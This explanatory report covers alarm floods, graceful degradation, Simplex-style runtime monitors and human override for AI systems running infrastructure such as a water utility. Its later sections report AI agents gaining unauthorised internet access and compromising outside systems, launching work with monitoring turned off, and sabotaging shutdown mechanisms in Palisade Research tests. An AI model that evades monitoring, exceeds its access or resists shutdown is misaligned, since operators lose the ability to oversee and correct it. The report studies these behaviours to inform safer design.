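An alarm is a simple form of escalation, and control rooms have struggled with too many alarms for decades. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in process plants, treats about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. It defines an alarm flood as starting when an operator receives ten or more alarms in ten minutes.

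Actual alarm rates can far exceed such limits. In the 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, two operators received 275 alarms from ordinary automation. If they shared the alarms equally, each received about one every five seconds.

The limits also cast doubt on the invented example's rate of one answer per person per minute. That rate may be realistic for a simple question about a junction, but if each request needs as much thought as a plant alarm, a person can manage about two in ten minutes. The ten requests that arrive every minute on an ordinary day would then need 50 staff instead of 20.

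### Experiments with operators and AI

Ranking alarms seems to help operators when many go off at once. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 people into four groups, each with a different level of support, and had them run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest test, the cooling system failed and set off a flood of alarms. Only a worker out in the plant could repair the cooling system, so the operator had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating.

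One group worked without help, and another had a system that ranked alarms and filtered out unimportant ones. The second group made fewer errors during the alarm flood and kept the plant running longer, but their cooling settings were further from the value the written procedure recommended. In two easier tests without alarm floods, the ranking made little difference.

If ranking had no effect, a gap in errors this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. But Amazu and colleagues compared the two groups on about 30 measures, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and ranking may help experienced operators less if they already know which alarms to ignore. The result is encouraging, but a utility shouldn't use it to predict how much its own error rate would fall.

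Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, used the same simulator to compare 21 people who received recommendations from an AI system with 20 who didn't. Those who received recommendations had smaller pupils during critical alarms, which suggests that they were under less mental strain. Differences in pulse, skin temperature and sweating weren't statistically significant. Lower strain is useful in a long emergency, but the measurements can't rule out that people were less strained because they were thinking less and accepting what the system recommended.

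Another possibility is to monitor the operators themselves. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, used live activity logs to predict operators' behaviour with 95.8 percent accuracy. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026), a paper on computer security teams, criticises designs that assume "a tireless reviewer" and argues for using such measurements to decide who should review an AI system's reasoning. A program could then send a request to the operator with the most attention to spare, though this doesn't help when everyone is overloaded.

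There is still no standard method for evaluating the assistance systems that grid operators use, according to *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*.

### Four remedies and what each gives up

The table applies the main remedies to the invented example, in which 100 requests a minute reach 20 staff.

| Remedy | Effect in the example | What it gives up |
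|---|---|---|
| More staff | About 100 people can keep up | Money, and practice for people who are rarely busy |
| Ranking requests | The most dangerous cases get answers first | Speed for everyone else |
| Grouping similar requests | If ten units share each question, staff make 10 decisions a minute | A separate look at each unit |
| General permission in advance | Units stop asking about the situations it covers | The human check, in unusual conditions |

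After the blackout, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for compulsory backup staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff help most if they are already at work. Half an hour into the storm, about 760 units are waiting. If 80 extra people then join the original 20, 280 units are still waiting ten minutes later. Outsiders also have difficulty judging how many people a company needs. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies refused in 2026 to disclose how often their vehicles need human help.

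Some of the debate was about where the assistants work, because half of Waymo's are overseas. Distance adds little to the delay, since a message takes about 0.25 seconds to travel between a car and an assistant abroad, compared with 0.15 seconds within the United States, and the stops lasted at least two minutes. Whether overseas assistants know local traffic rules is a separate concern.

Ranking the stopped units is easy, but it doesn't increase the number that staff can help. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 units are in places where a stop is dangerous, and the staff always answer them first. Those units get help almost at once, while the wait for the others rises from 40 minutes to more than 70. The ranking also needs the right information, and a stationary car may have no way to detect that an ambulance two streets away needs the road. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo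 to connect their "avoid the area" notices to its software, but Waymo's representative wouldn't commit to this at the hearing. Smith points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the best car to help first may be the one that frees several more.

California has given robotaxi companies a reason to put emergency services first. A 2024 law required them, by July 2026, to let emergency workers reach a human operator within 30 seconds. A company could meet that rule by hiring people to answer the phone, without moving the cars. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that a newer law will penalise companies whose cars block emergency vehicles for more than 30 minutes, but only from July 2028.

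Grouping requests saves the most work when the questions really are the same. Suppose two pumping stations both report that the reservoir depth has stayed at 4 metres for an hour. The first station's sensor is stuck and its reservoir is emptying, while the second station's pump is delivering exactly what the town draws. An operator who answers both with "ignore the sensor and run the pump at full speed" saves the first town's supply but floods the second station. Before grouping requests, the software should compare a second measurement from each station, such as the flow through the pipe.

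Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars general permission to proceed without asking a person. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This prevents a queue of requests and is probably the best of the four remedies when the same simple question keeps recurring. But it also removes a human check in the conditions that led the designers to want one.

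The value of that check depends on how often the assistants told a car not to go, which Waymo hasn't published. If they nearly always confirmed the car's plan, the check added delay and little safety. But removing it could lead to deaths if they stopped even one car in a hundred from driving into danger. The assistants can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant.

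A company can limit the risk by restricting what a general permission covers and how long it lasts. The permission might cover only dark traffic signals within a marked area and expire after two hours. At the pumping stations, an operator could let every agent switch to its backup depth sensor until 06:00, but still require agents to ask before draining a reservoir. Someone has to notice the emergency and issue the permission before requests pile up, so Waymo's new alert matters as much as the permission itself.

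Of the four remedies, all but advance permission also need a working connection. Smith notes that if the power cut had disabled all wireless communication, the cars couldn't have received help, however many assistants were waiting. Each unit therefore needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers.

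## Graceful degradation

Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order, least important first, instead of all at once. An automated system needs a plan for this when nobody answers its request for help in time. The plan needs a ranked list of service levels and rules for moving down the list and back up.

Suppose an AI system runs the hilltop pumping station and forty others. The utility might rank its service levels like this:

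| Level | What keeps running | What is lost | When to move down to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI system fills reservoirs when electricity is cheap and plans maintenance | Nothing | Normal operation |
| 2 | The AI system only keeps reservoirs between their limits | Savings on electricity | Decisions take longer than 30 seconds |
| 3 | Each station's PLC starts and stops its own pump | Coordination between stations | The PLC has had no valid command for five minutes |
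| 4 | The PLC supplies homes and the hospital | Water for factories | The reservoir falls below 1.5 metres |
| 5 | Nothing: the pump is off and the outlet valve is closed | All water | A main pipe bursts |

Each trigger is something a machine can measure, so nobody has to debate it during a storm. The PLC must be able to move to level 3 on its own, because a broken data link would also block any order to do so. The utility could require 30 minutes of normal conditions before the station moves back up, and allow only one level at a time, so that the station doesn't keep switching back and forth.

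Graceful degradation is easy to confuse with other ways of dealing with a fault. Suppose a pumping station's main pump breaks. A reserve pump is redundancy, and the automatic switch to it is failover. If the reserve pump delivers just as much water, the station continues at full function. If it is half the size and the station cuts off the factories to supply the homes, the service has degraded gracefully. A station with no reserve pump can only stop in a safe state, a condition in which it can stay without causing harm.

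### Load shedding in computers and power grids

Load shedding means deliberately dropping some work, or disconnecting some customers, to keep the rest going. Suppose a controller can make 100 decisions a minute and a storm sends it 150 requests a minute, of which 30 concern urgent faults, 50 concern routine adjustments, and 70 concern electricity prices and reports. If the controller accepts everything, its backlog grows by 50 requests a minute and the urgent requests wait with the rest. If it drops the 70 requests about prices and reports, the mean time from request to decision in the simple queue model is 3 seconds.

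Refusing a request also uses capacity. If a refusal uses a tenth as much capacity as a decision, 70 refusals use as much as seven decisions, and the mean time rises to about 4.6 seconds. The utility should set the ranking itself, since otherwise an agent could label all its requests urgent. It should also stop senders from immediately repeating refused requests, which would add to the load.

A power grid sheds load by disconnecting customers. When a power station fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Relays all over the grid can measure this without any communication. At first, the frequency falls at a rate of about

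f × P / (2 × H × S),

where f is the normal frequency, P the missing power and S the rated capacity of the connected generators. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy in the generators' spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose a 50-hertz grid with 25,000 megawatts of generators and an H of 5 seconds loses 2,500 megawatts. The frequency falls by half a hertz a second and would reach 49 hertz in two seconds if nothing else responded.

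Engineers assign each group of customers a frequency threshold in advance, and relays disconnect the group when the grid's frequency falls to that threshold. They plan this ahead because no person can choose within two seconds which customers to disconnect, and a language model would probably be too slow as well.

Graceful degradation works for shortages that engineers planned for. On 9 August 2019, Britain lost several sources of power in quick succession, and the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. Over a million customers lost power for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), but the rest of the country kept its supply.

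### The Apollo 11 landing computer

The best-known case of load shedding in a computer involved ordinary software. On 20 July 1969, as Apollo 11 descended to the Moon, a radar that the landing didn't need sent a stream of meaningless signals to the guidance computer. Counting them took more than a tenth of the computer's time.

Every two seconds, the computer started a job that updated the spacecraft's position and speed and worked out how to steer. With so much time lost, one copy of the job sometimes hadn't finished when the next started. Unfinished copies filled the small memory reserved for jobs, and the computer displayed a 1202 or 1201 alarm. It then restarted almost instantly, discarded all waiting jobs and resumed only those the programmers had protected, using recently saved values.

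The computer's restarts removed old copies of the steering job and a display that the astronauts had requested, while the latest copy of the steering job kept running. Popular accounts often say that the computer dropped radar tasks, but Don Eyles, who helped program the landing software, later explained that the radar signals weren't tasks.

A restart cleared the backlog but didn't remove its cause, so the alarm returned. Five alarms occurred in under five minutes. Three of them came within about 40 seconds, after a new phase of the landing gave the computer more work. The load eased when Neil Armstrong took over part of the steering by hand.

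The people on the ground also had to recognise what was happening. In a simulation about two weeks earlier, flight controllers had called off a landing unnecessarily because of a similar alarm. The engineer Jack Garman then wrote down the alarms and what to do about each. During the real descent, he and the guidance officer Steve Bales advised continuing as long as the alarm didn't recur too often.

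Only part of this design carries over to AI. Apollo's programmers knew every job in the computer and roughly how long it took. An agent built on a language model plans its steps as it goes, so engineers can't mark the essential ones beforehand. They can still rank whole functions, such as keeping reservoirs full and writing reports, and give the essential ones to separate, ordinary software.

### The Iberian blackout

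Automatic load shedding can work correctly and still not prevent a blackout. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, when ordinary automation and grid management failed. The blackout affected over 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

The grid's underlying problem was high voltage. Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. When the voltage gets too high for a generator, its relays disconnect it. The generator then stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

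ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence of events. Generation totalling 355 megawatts disconnected near Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and its frequency was dropping.

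Load shedding then began. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own report, lists the steps in Spain:

| Frequency | What the relays disconnected |
|---|---|
| 49.5 hertz | About 2,000 megawatts of pumps that move water uphill to store energy |
| 49.3 hertz | Another 588 megawatts of pumps |
| 49 hertz and below | Large industrial customers, about 1,402 megawatts in all, and parts of the local distribution networks |

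The grid collapsed at 12:33:24, about five seconds after the frequency had begun to drop.

#### How well the shedding worked

According to Power Magazine, the final official report, which a panel of 49 experts published in March 2026, found that load shedding had met the applicable requirements in both countries. The evidence is stronger for the high-voltage transmission grid than for the local networks. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) cites the panel's finding that shedding operated correctly at transmission level, but also its remark that local network companies had few detailed recordings. Red Eléctrica had earlier said that it couldn't assess shedding on the local networks because the companies hadn't reported how much load was disconnected and when.

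Shedding could not stop the collapse because it corrects low frequency, and the generators were disconnecting because of high voltage. It may have made matters worse, since disconnecting demand raises the voltage. Red Eléctrica, which operated the grid and so has an interest in the question, says shedding helped spread the voltage problem to the northern half of Spain. The physical effect isn't in dispute, and Albustami and Taha also list load and pump disconnection among the events that raise voltage. But without shedding, the frequency would have fallen even faster, so by then there was probably no good option left.

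A better chance to prevent the blackout came earlier. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automatic switching and emergency plans that also respond to fast voltage changes. It also recommended that load shedding account for local solar power, because disconnecting a district with many solar panels removes supply as well as demand.

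A utility that lists service levels for an AI system could make the same kind of mistake. Switching from the AI system to the PLCs helps if the AI system is slow or wrong, but not if a shared depth sensor is faulty. Engineers should test each step down against several kinds of fault to find any it makes worse.

### The Simplex architecture

Load shedding begins when there is already too much work or too little power. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a design that acts earlier, called the Simplex architecture. It has an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify, a simple fallback controller, which engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches between them. It works as follows:

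1. Engineers work out all the conditions from which the fallback controller can still keep the process safe. Call this set R.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor calculates every condition the process might reach under that command before the fallback could take over.
4. If all of those conditions lie within R, the command goes ahead.
5. If any lies outside R, the monitor rejects the command and the fallback takes over.
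6. Once the process is comfortably back within R, the monitor may return control to the advanced controller.

The test in steps 3 to 5 is

conditions the process might reach ⊆ R.

Sha (2008) says in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the monitor allows a command unless it might lead to instability. The monitor therefore doesn't need to judge whether the command is wise. This makes the design attractive for AI, because engineers often can't tell whether a learned model's output is the best one, but may be able to calculate whether a tank could overflow.

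Sha illustrates the idea with a hospital pump that gives morphine when the patient presses a button. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, but the pump as a whole must still be safe. The same reasoning lets engineers use an AI system they don't fully understand, provided that the simple part is reliable. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part always runs on time.

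An ordinary failover usually happens only after a controller has failed, while Simplex switches when the process is about to leave the region where the fallback can help, even if the advanced controller appears to be working perfectly. In Ohio in 2003, the standby server did not take over until 27 minutes after the alarms had stopped, a delay that would make a Simplex monitor of little use.

#### A tank that must not overflow

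Suppose a learned model controls the flow into a tank that overflows at 9.5 metres. At full flow the water rises 0.02 metres a second. A monitor checks the level every 10 seconds. The fallback controller closes the inlet valve, which takes 20 seconds because closing it faster would send a pressure surge through the pipe.

In the worst case, the water passes the switching level just after a check. It then rises for 10 seconds before the next check and for up to 20 seconds while the valve closes:

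0.02 × (10 + 20) = 0.6 metres.

The fallback must therefore take over by 8.9 metres. This is slightly cautious, because the flow decreases as the valve closes. But if the sensor might read 0.1 metres too low, that would be a reason to switch at 8.8 metres.

Now suppose the monitor runs on the same computer as the AI system, and an overload delays it by 40 seconds. The water can then rise by

0.02 × (10 + 40 + 20) = 1.4 metres,

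and the limit falls to 8.1 metres. If the engineers leave it at 8.9, enough water can flow in to reach 10.3 metres, so the tank overflows. The overload has made a correct safety rule wrong without anyone changing the rule.

The utility could set the limit permanently at 8.1 metres, but it would lose 0.8 metres of usable depth to guard against a rare delay. Running the monitor on a separate computer would be better. An independent timer that closes the valve if 15 seconds pass without a completed check also helps. The worst case is then 15 seconds of waiting and 20 seconds of closing, so a limit of 8.8 metres is low enough however long the monitor is delayed.

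The example also works only if closing the valve is safe. If the water has nowhere else to go, a pipe or another tank upstream may overflow instead.

### Simplex with learned controllers

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) applied the design to neural networks, which they treat as untrustworthy by definition. They ran the neural network and the safety functions on one chip, isolated from each other by a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into separate virtual machines. The safety functions, which include the monitor and the fallback controller, can also take over when the network's answer arrives too late.

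They tested this on a pendulum that a motorised arm had to keep upright and on a small wheeled rover. In both tests, the fallback prevented faults that the neural network would have caused. For the pendulum, they calculated the region from which the fallback could recover. For the rover, they used a simpler safety envelope, a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles, which suits situations that are hard to describe with equations. A waterworks would probably need some such limits too, which protect only against the dangers that engineers thought to include.

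Switching back and forth can itself make a machine unstable. Nesti and colleagues mention one remedy, hysteresis, which uses a different threshold for each direction of the switch. For example, the tank's fallback could take over at 8.9 metres and return control only when the water has fallen to 8 metres.

A cautious fallback also restricts the advanced controller, which may only go where the fallback can recover. To loosen this restriction, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues gave mobile robots several fallback controllers and a method for choosing between them (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, 2026). The system remained safe both when the researchers introduced faults and when the advanced controller was a model trained to imitate another controller.

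*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, requires the fallback only to keep or restore safety, not to do everything the AI system does. In the tank example, the AI system might balance water quality, demand and electricity prices, while the fallback only closes a valve. A smaller language model could provide an intermediate level of service, but it would make a poor last resort because engineers can't verify it and it may share the larger model's errors.

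Simplex should also let a utility update its AI model without verifying the whole system again, because the safety argument rests on the monitor and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a common way of certifying monitors violates the conditions for this. If engineers measured a monitor's error rate on the old model's commands, that rate may not hold for a new model that makes different mistakes. A utility should therefore retest the monitor after each update, unless it can show that the monitor works for any command.

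The monitor also needs accurate information about the process. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex design to perception, the software that identifies what is around a vehicle, and lets the safety component and the learned component work together. *GURU* (2026) extends Simplex from a single control loop to a hierarchy of AI agents, with a rules engine that selects between the agents and verified algorithms.

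The pendulum and robot experiments are encouraging, but engineers can model such machines far more precisely than a regional grid. The experiments therefore support using Simplex for a single tank or pump much more strongly than for a whole network.

### Where stopping is not safe

Simplex is easiest to apply when the fallback can stop the process. An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback must be able to fly it. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight control software is complex, while the secondary controller uses rules that were developed for the Boeing 747 and had been in use for more than 25 years. The aircraft should always stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Both controllers are ordinary automation. An AI controller would need a fallback as capable as the 777's, and a new kind of aircraft may have no older controller to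 reuse.

A power grid can't stop safely either, because stopping it causes a blackout. But it can disconnect one part to save another. When the Iberian grid fell out of step, relays disconnected the lines to France, and Red Eléctrica concluded that this kept the French grid from collapsing too. The failure was total in Spain and Portugal, but the rest of the European grid kept running.

Some states are safe only for a limited time. The hilltop pump, for instance, can stay off only until the reservoir runs dry. An AI system that stops the pump because of a doubtful reading therefore needs a second step to take when that time runs out.

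Stopping can also be safe for one unit but harmful to the whole system. Each Spanish generator that disconnected was protecting its own equipment, but together the disconnections brought down the grid. The panel found that many protection settings didn't meet the requirements or suit the grid's needs, and some generators disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief voltage peak to pass. In San Francisco, waiting at a dark traffic signal was cautious for one Waymo car but blocked roads when many cars did it. During the British power failure of 2019, some trains shut down because of the low frequency and couldn't restart until a technician arrived, which stranded passengers and blocked the lines.

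Engineers who write a stopping rule should therefore ask what happens if every unit follows it at once. Suppose each of the 41 pumping stations stops when it loses its data link. One stopped station does little harm because neighbouring stations normally supply the missing water, but if a storm cuts all the links, every station stops. It would be better for each PLC to keep controlling its pump with the simple start-and-stop rule, and to shut the station down only for a local danger such as a burst pipe.

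*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a framework that checks whether a high-level command leaves a vehicle able to finish its journey, which includes reaching its checkpoints, avoiding restricted areas and staying within its remaining budget. Earlier work focused mainly on local safety, such as avoiding collisions. Infrastructure would need a similar check across many units, which is harder because no single unit can observe all the others.

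### What a fallback costs

A fallback takes money and work even if nobody ever needs it. Staff have to maintain its equipment, update its settings when the plant changes, and test it. A fallback can also reduce performance. In the tank example, switching at 8.9 metres instead of 9.5 gives up about 6 percent of the tank's depth.

Testing matters because a fallback can break without anyone noticing. If hidden faults occur at random, at a rate of r a year, and staff find and repair them only at tests T years apart, the share of time for which the fallback is broken is about

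r × T / 2,

as long as r × T is small. Suppose a fallback develops a hidden fault once every ten years on average. With monthly tests it is broken about 0.4 percent of the time, and with yearly tests about 5 percent. If the tests are three years apart, the share is about 14 percent, or roughly one chance in seven that it fails when the utility needs it.

The Iberian blackout demonstrated this risk. To restart a grid without outside help, some power stations must be able to start without power from it, which is called a black start. Several attempts to restore Spanish regions this way failed, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint exercises at least every three years, along with voice links that work for 24 hours without public telephone networks. Whether three years is often enough depends on how quickly the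 equipment develops faults. Full tests are expensive and disruptive, so operators may need smaller checks in between.

People need practice too, because those who rarely run a plant by hand lose the skill, as Bainbridge warned. Exercises are most useful when staff do the work with the AI system switched off, since reading a procedure won't reveal a missing password or a stuck valve. Such exercises are also the only convincing way to find out whether a utility can revert to non-AI systems, which official advice says it should be able to do.

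Even skilled staff may handle only a fraction of the normal work by hand. In the UK air traffic failure, staff could manually enter less than a tenth of a busy hour's flight plans. Suppose all 41 pumping stations lose both the AI system and their PLCs on a hot day, when a reservoir at 3 metres lasts five hours. Two crews who each need an hour per station can reach ten stations in that time. The utility has to decide beforehand which ten the crews will visit first and how the other districts will get water.

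A utility can reduce these costs by using the fallback regularly. If every station runs on its PLC alone for one day a month, the staff get practice and the utility finds hidden faults. The utility gives up some of the AI system's savings on those days, but it learns how large the savings are.

### Returning to full service in stages

Restoring everything at once can cause a second failure. After a blackout, the first working generators supply a small isolated part of the grid, which reacts strongly to any change. If that part has 100 megawatts of generators and an inertia constant of 5 seconds, reconnecting a district that uses 20 megawatts initially makes the frequency fall by one hertz per second. Reconnecting a block of 2 megawatts makes it fall a tenth as fast, which gives the generators time to respond.

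Demand is also higher than usual after a blackout, because refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all start together. Solar systems that reconnect without coordination make restoring power harder still. The panel found that renewable generation that operators couldn't control made it hard to keep isolated areas stable.

Spain restored its grid from three main areas, partly with power from France and Morocco. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00, roughly 15 hours after a collapse that took less than 90 seconds.

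A computer controller recovering from overload should likewise admit requests gradually and discard any that have expired. If it has refused 70 requests a minute for an hour, 4,200 may return as soon as it accepts them again. For much the same reason, AWS kept its limits on launching new servers for hours after its database had recovered in October 2025.

When an AI system returns after a fault, the utility can give back its authority in stages as well. At first the system could only recommend commands while the PLCs run the pumps, so staff can compare its recommendations with what the PLCs do. It could then control one station, then five, and finally all 41, with a waiting period before each step. Pumps that have stopped should also restart a few at a time, because an electric motor can draw several times its normal current when it starts. If all 41 stations started their pumps together,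 they could trip the power supply and shut down every station again.

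## Human override

Human override is the power of a person to replace an automated system's decision with their own. A plan for graceful degradation moves control when a measurement crosses a limit preset by engineers, but an automated system can also be wrong when every measurement is within its limits. Suppose the fire brigade phones the water company to say that it will soon draw heavily on the hilltop reservoir. The AI system has no information about the fire and is keeping the pump off until electricity gets cheaper, so the operator who took the call needs to start the pump at once.

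Override differs from prior approval because a system subject only to override acts unless someone intervenes. A utility can also have approval without override. For example, an operator might be able to reject any proposal to stop a pump but have no way to start it.

Supervision means watching what the system does. An operator with a screen but no switch can supervise the pump but can't override anything. Shutdown turns off the whole AI system, which may be more than the operator wants if only one pump has to run until midnight. Shutdown also doesn't start the pump if the AI system's last command was "pump off" and the PLC still follows it.

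A human override also has to stay in effect. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, caused a program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down. MCAS was ordinary automation rather than AI, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. The pilots could cancel each push with a switch on the control column, but the program pushed again five seconds after they let go. They countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Only a separate pair of switches, which cut power to the motor MCAS used, would have stopped the program from pushing the nose down again.

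### What a working override needs

An override works only if a person knows there is a problem and has the authority and time to act. They also need a control channel that doesn't depend on the system they are overriding, and a workable state to put the process in.

#### Knowing that there is a problem

In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had the power to act but didn't know that their alarms had frozen. OpenAI had a similar problem with AI agents in July 2026. OpenAI says that agents in a cybersecurity test had gained internet access, and that by 4 July their activity had caused an outage on an internal server. The security team removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. The agents then compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant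 loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI discovered and disclosed two new incidents it classed as critical only months after they happened.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term "monitorability" for how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitoring is easier at a waterworks because much of the evidence is physical. A float switch, a flow meter or a call from a household with dry taps can reveal a problem even if the AI system's reports look normal. The operator should therefore receive some measurements that don't pass through the AI system.

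#### The right and the time to act

When the Piper Alpha oil platform caught fire in the North Sea in July 1988, the neighbouring Claymore platform kept pumping oil into their shared pipeline, which fed the fire. Claymore's manager didn't have permission from the company's control centre to stop. The disaster killed 167 people. It involved no AI, but the lesson applies to any operator who must phone a superior before overriding an automated system. A utility can give the operator on shift written authority to override the system without asking, and promise not to punish an override that was reasonable at the time but proves unnecessary.

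The 737 MAX shows that designers can misjudge whether people will respond in time. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. Investigators for the US Congress later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

A utility can check the time with a simple sum. An override succeeds only if

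time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm.

Suppose a wrongly dosed batch of water reaches the first taps 40 minutes after it leaves the plant. A laboratory test takes 30 minutes, the operator needs 5 to decide, and closing the outlet valve takes 10. The override therefore takes 45 minutes and comes too late, even if no step is delayed. Replacing the laboratory test with a sensor that detects the wrong dose in 2 minutes cuts the total to 17.

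#### An independent channel

On 4 October 2021, a failure of ordinary automation took Facebook and its sister services offline for about six hours. A command sent during routine maintenance disconnected the company's data centres, and a bug in a checking tool let the command through. Engineers couldn't correct the mistake remotely because their access ran over the network that had failed, and many of their tools for investigating outages had failed too. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures designed to keep intruders out slowed them down.

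When the Canadian telephone company Rogers had a national outage in July 2022, its staff could not coordinate the repair at first because their phones used the company's own network. Rogers had to send them SIM cards from other operators.

At the pumping station, an override button that sends its command through the AI system's software will fail when that software hangs. A key switch on the pump's control panel, wired directly to the motor starter, will still work, but someone has to drive to it. A utility with 41 stations therefore also needs a separate radio or telephone link to the PLCs for cases that can't wait for a driver.

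#### A workable state

In March 2019 the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, another 737 MAX, did use the switches that cut power to the motor MCAS was using. The switches worked as Boeing intended and stopped the program, but the aircraft was out of balance and flying so fast that the pilots couldn't turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

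In December 2015, hackers took over control systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the breakers still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. At a pumping station, the fallback is usually the start-and-stop rule in the station's programmable logic controller (PLC).

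### Withdrawing authority down a chain

An override also has to reach every system to which the AI system has passed authority. For example, if the operator wants to take control back from the chain of regional agent, station agent and test agent, the override has to reach all three.

Each lease lasts 30 seconds, and the giver renews it every 30 seconds if its own authority is still valid at that moment. The operator stops renewing the regional agent's lease. With the worst possible timing, the authority ends as follows:

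| Seconds since the last renewal by the operator | What happens | Who still has authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operator decides to withdraw authority just after renewing it | All three agents |
| Just under 30 | The regional agent renews the station agent's lease | All three agents |
| 30 | The regional agent's lease ends | Station agent and test agent |
| Just under 60 | The station agent renews the test agent's lease | Station agent and test agent |
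| 60 | The station agent's lease ends | Test agent |
| 90 | The test agent's lease ends | None of them |

The longest delay is

number of links × length of each lease = 3 × 30 = 90 seconds.

If the renewals happen at random times relative to each other, the average delay is half of this, or 45 seconds. In 90 seconds the pump moves five cubic metres of water, enough to raise the reservoir by one centimetre, so the delay does little harm there. The same delay could be disastrous in a power grid. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first group of generators disconnected near Granada.

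The most reliable way to withdraw the agents' authority is to send the withdrawal directly to the equipment. If the agents' grants carry numbers up to 43, the operator can tell the PLC to reject every command numbered below 44. That one message ends the authority of all three agents, and would do the same for a chain of twenty. If the storm blocks the message, the leases still run out within 90 seconds. The message should also switch the PLC to its own start-and-stop rule, since otherwise the pump would be left without a controller.

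A utility could also forbid any lease to outlast the one above it, as the containment rule requires. All authority would then end within 30 seconds of the operator's last renewal. But renewals would have to pass quickly from the top of the chain to the bottom, and one late message would cut off every agent below it. Using five-second leases instead would reduce the longest delay to 15 seconds but require six times as many renewals, which is a burden when data links are failing.

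Tomašev and colleagues propose an automatic version of direct withdrawal, in which a sign of suspicious behaviour immediately invalidates active permissions along the whole chain. Because the system at the start of a chain often can't observe the one at the far end, they suggest that each agent monitor the next one and send signed reports back up the chain. These reports are useful in normal operation but a poor basis for an override, because the agent that writes them may be the one that has gone wrong. Access-control software outside the agents should therefore record every grant and refuse commands made under unrecorded grants.

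OpenAI found several cases in which an agent had launched new work with monitoring turned off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The company could still monitor the agent but not what it had launched. These were software tasks inside OpenAI, but a utility that listed only the agents it had started itself would also miss whatever those agents launched.

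### How AI agents have behaved under oversight

A programmable logic controller (PLC) cannot resist a key switch, but an AI agent with access to other software may be able to interfere with the people overseeing it. Tests and company disclosures from 2025 and 2026 show that some agents did so.

The tests closest to human override come from Palisade Research, a US non-profit. In 2025 it found that several leading models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. In some versions of the test, this happened in up to 97 percent of runs. The rate varied widely with the model and the wording of the instructions, so the figure doesn't predict how an agent would behave in a control room.

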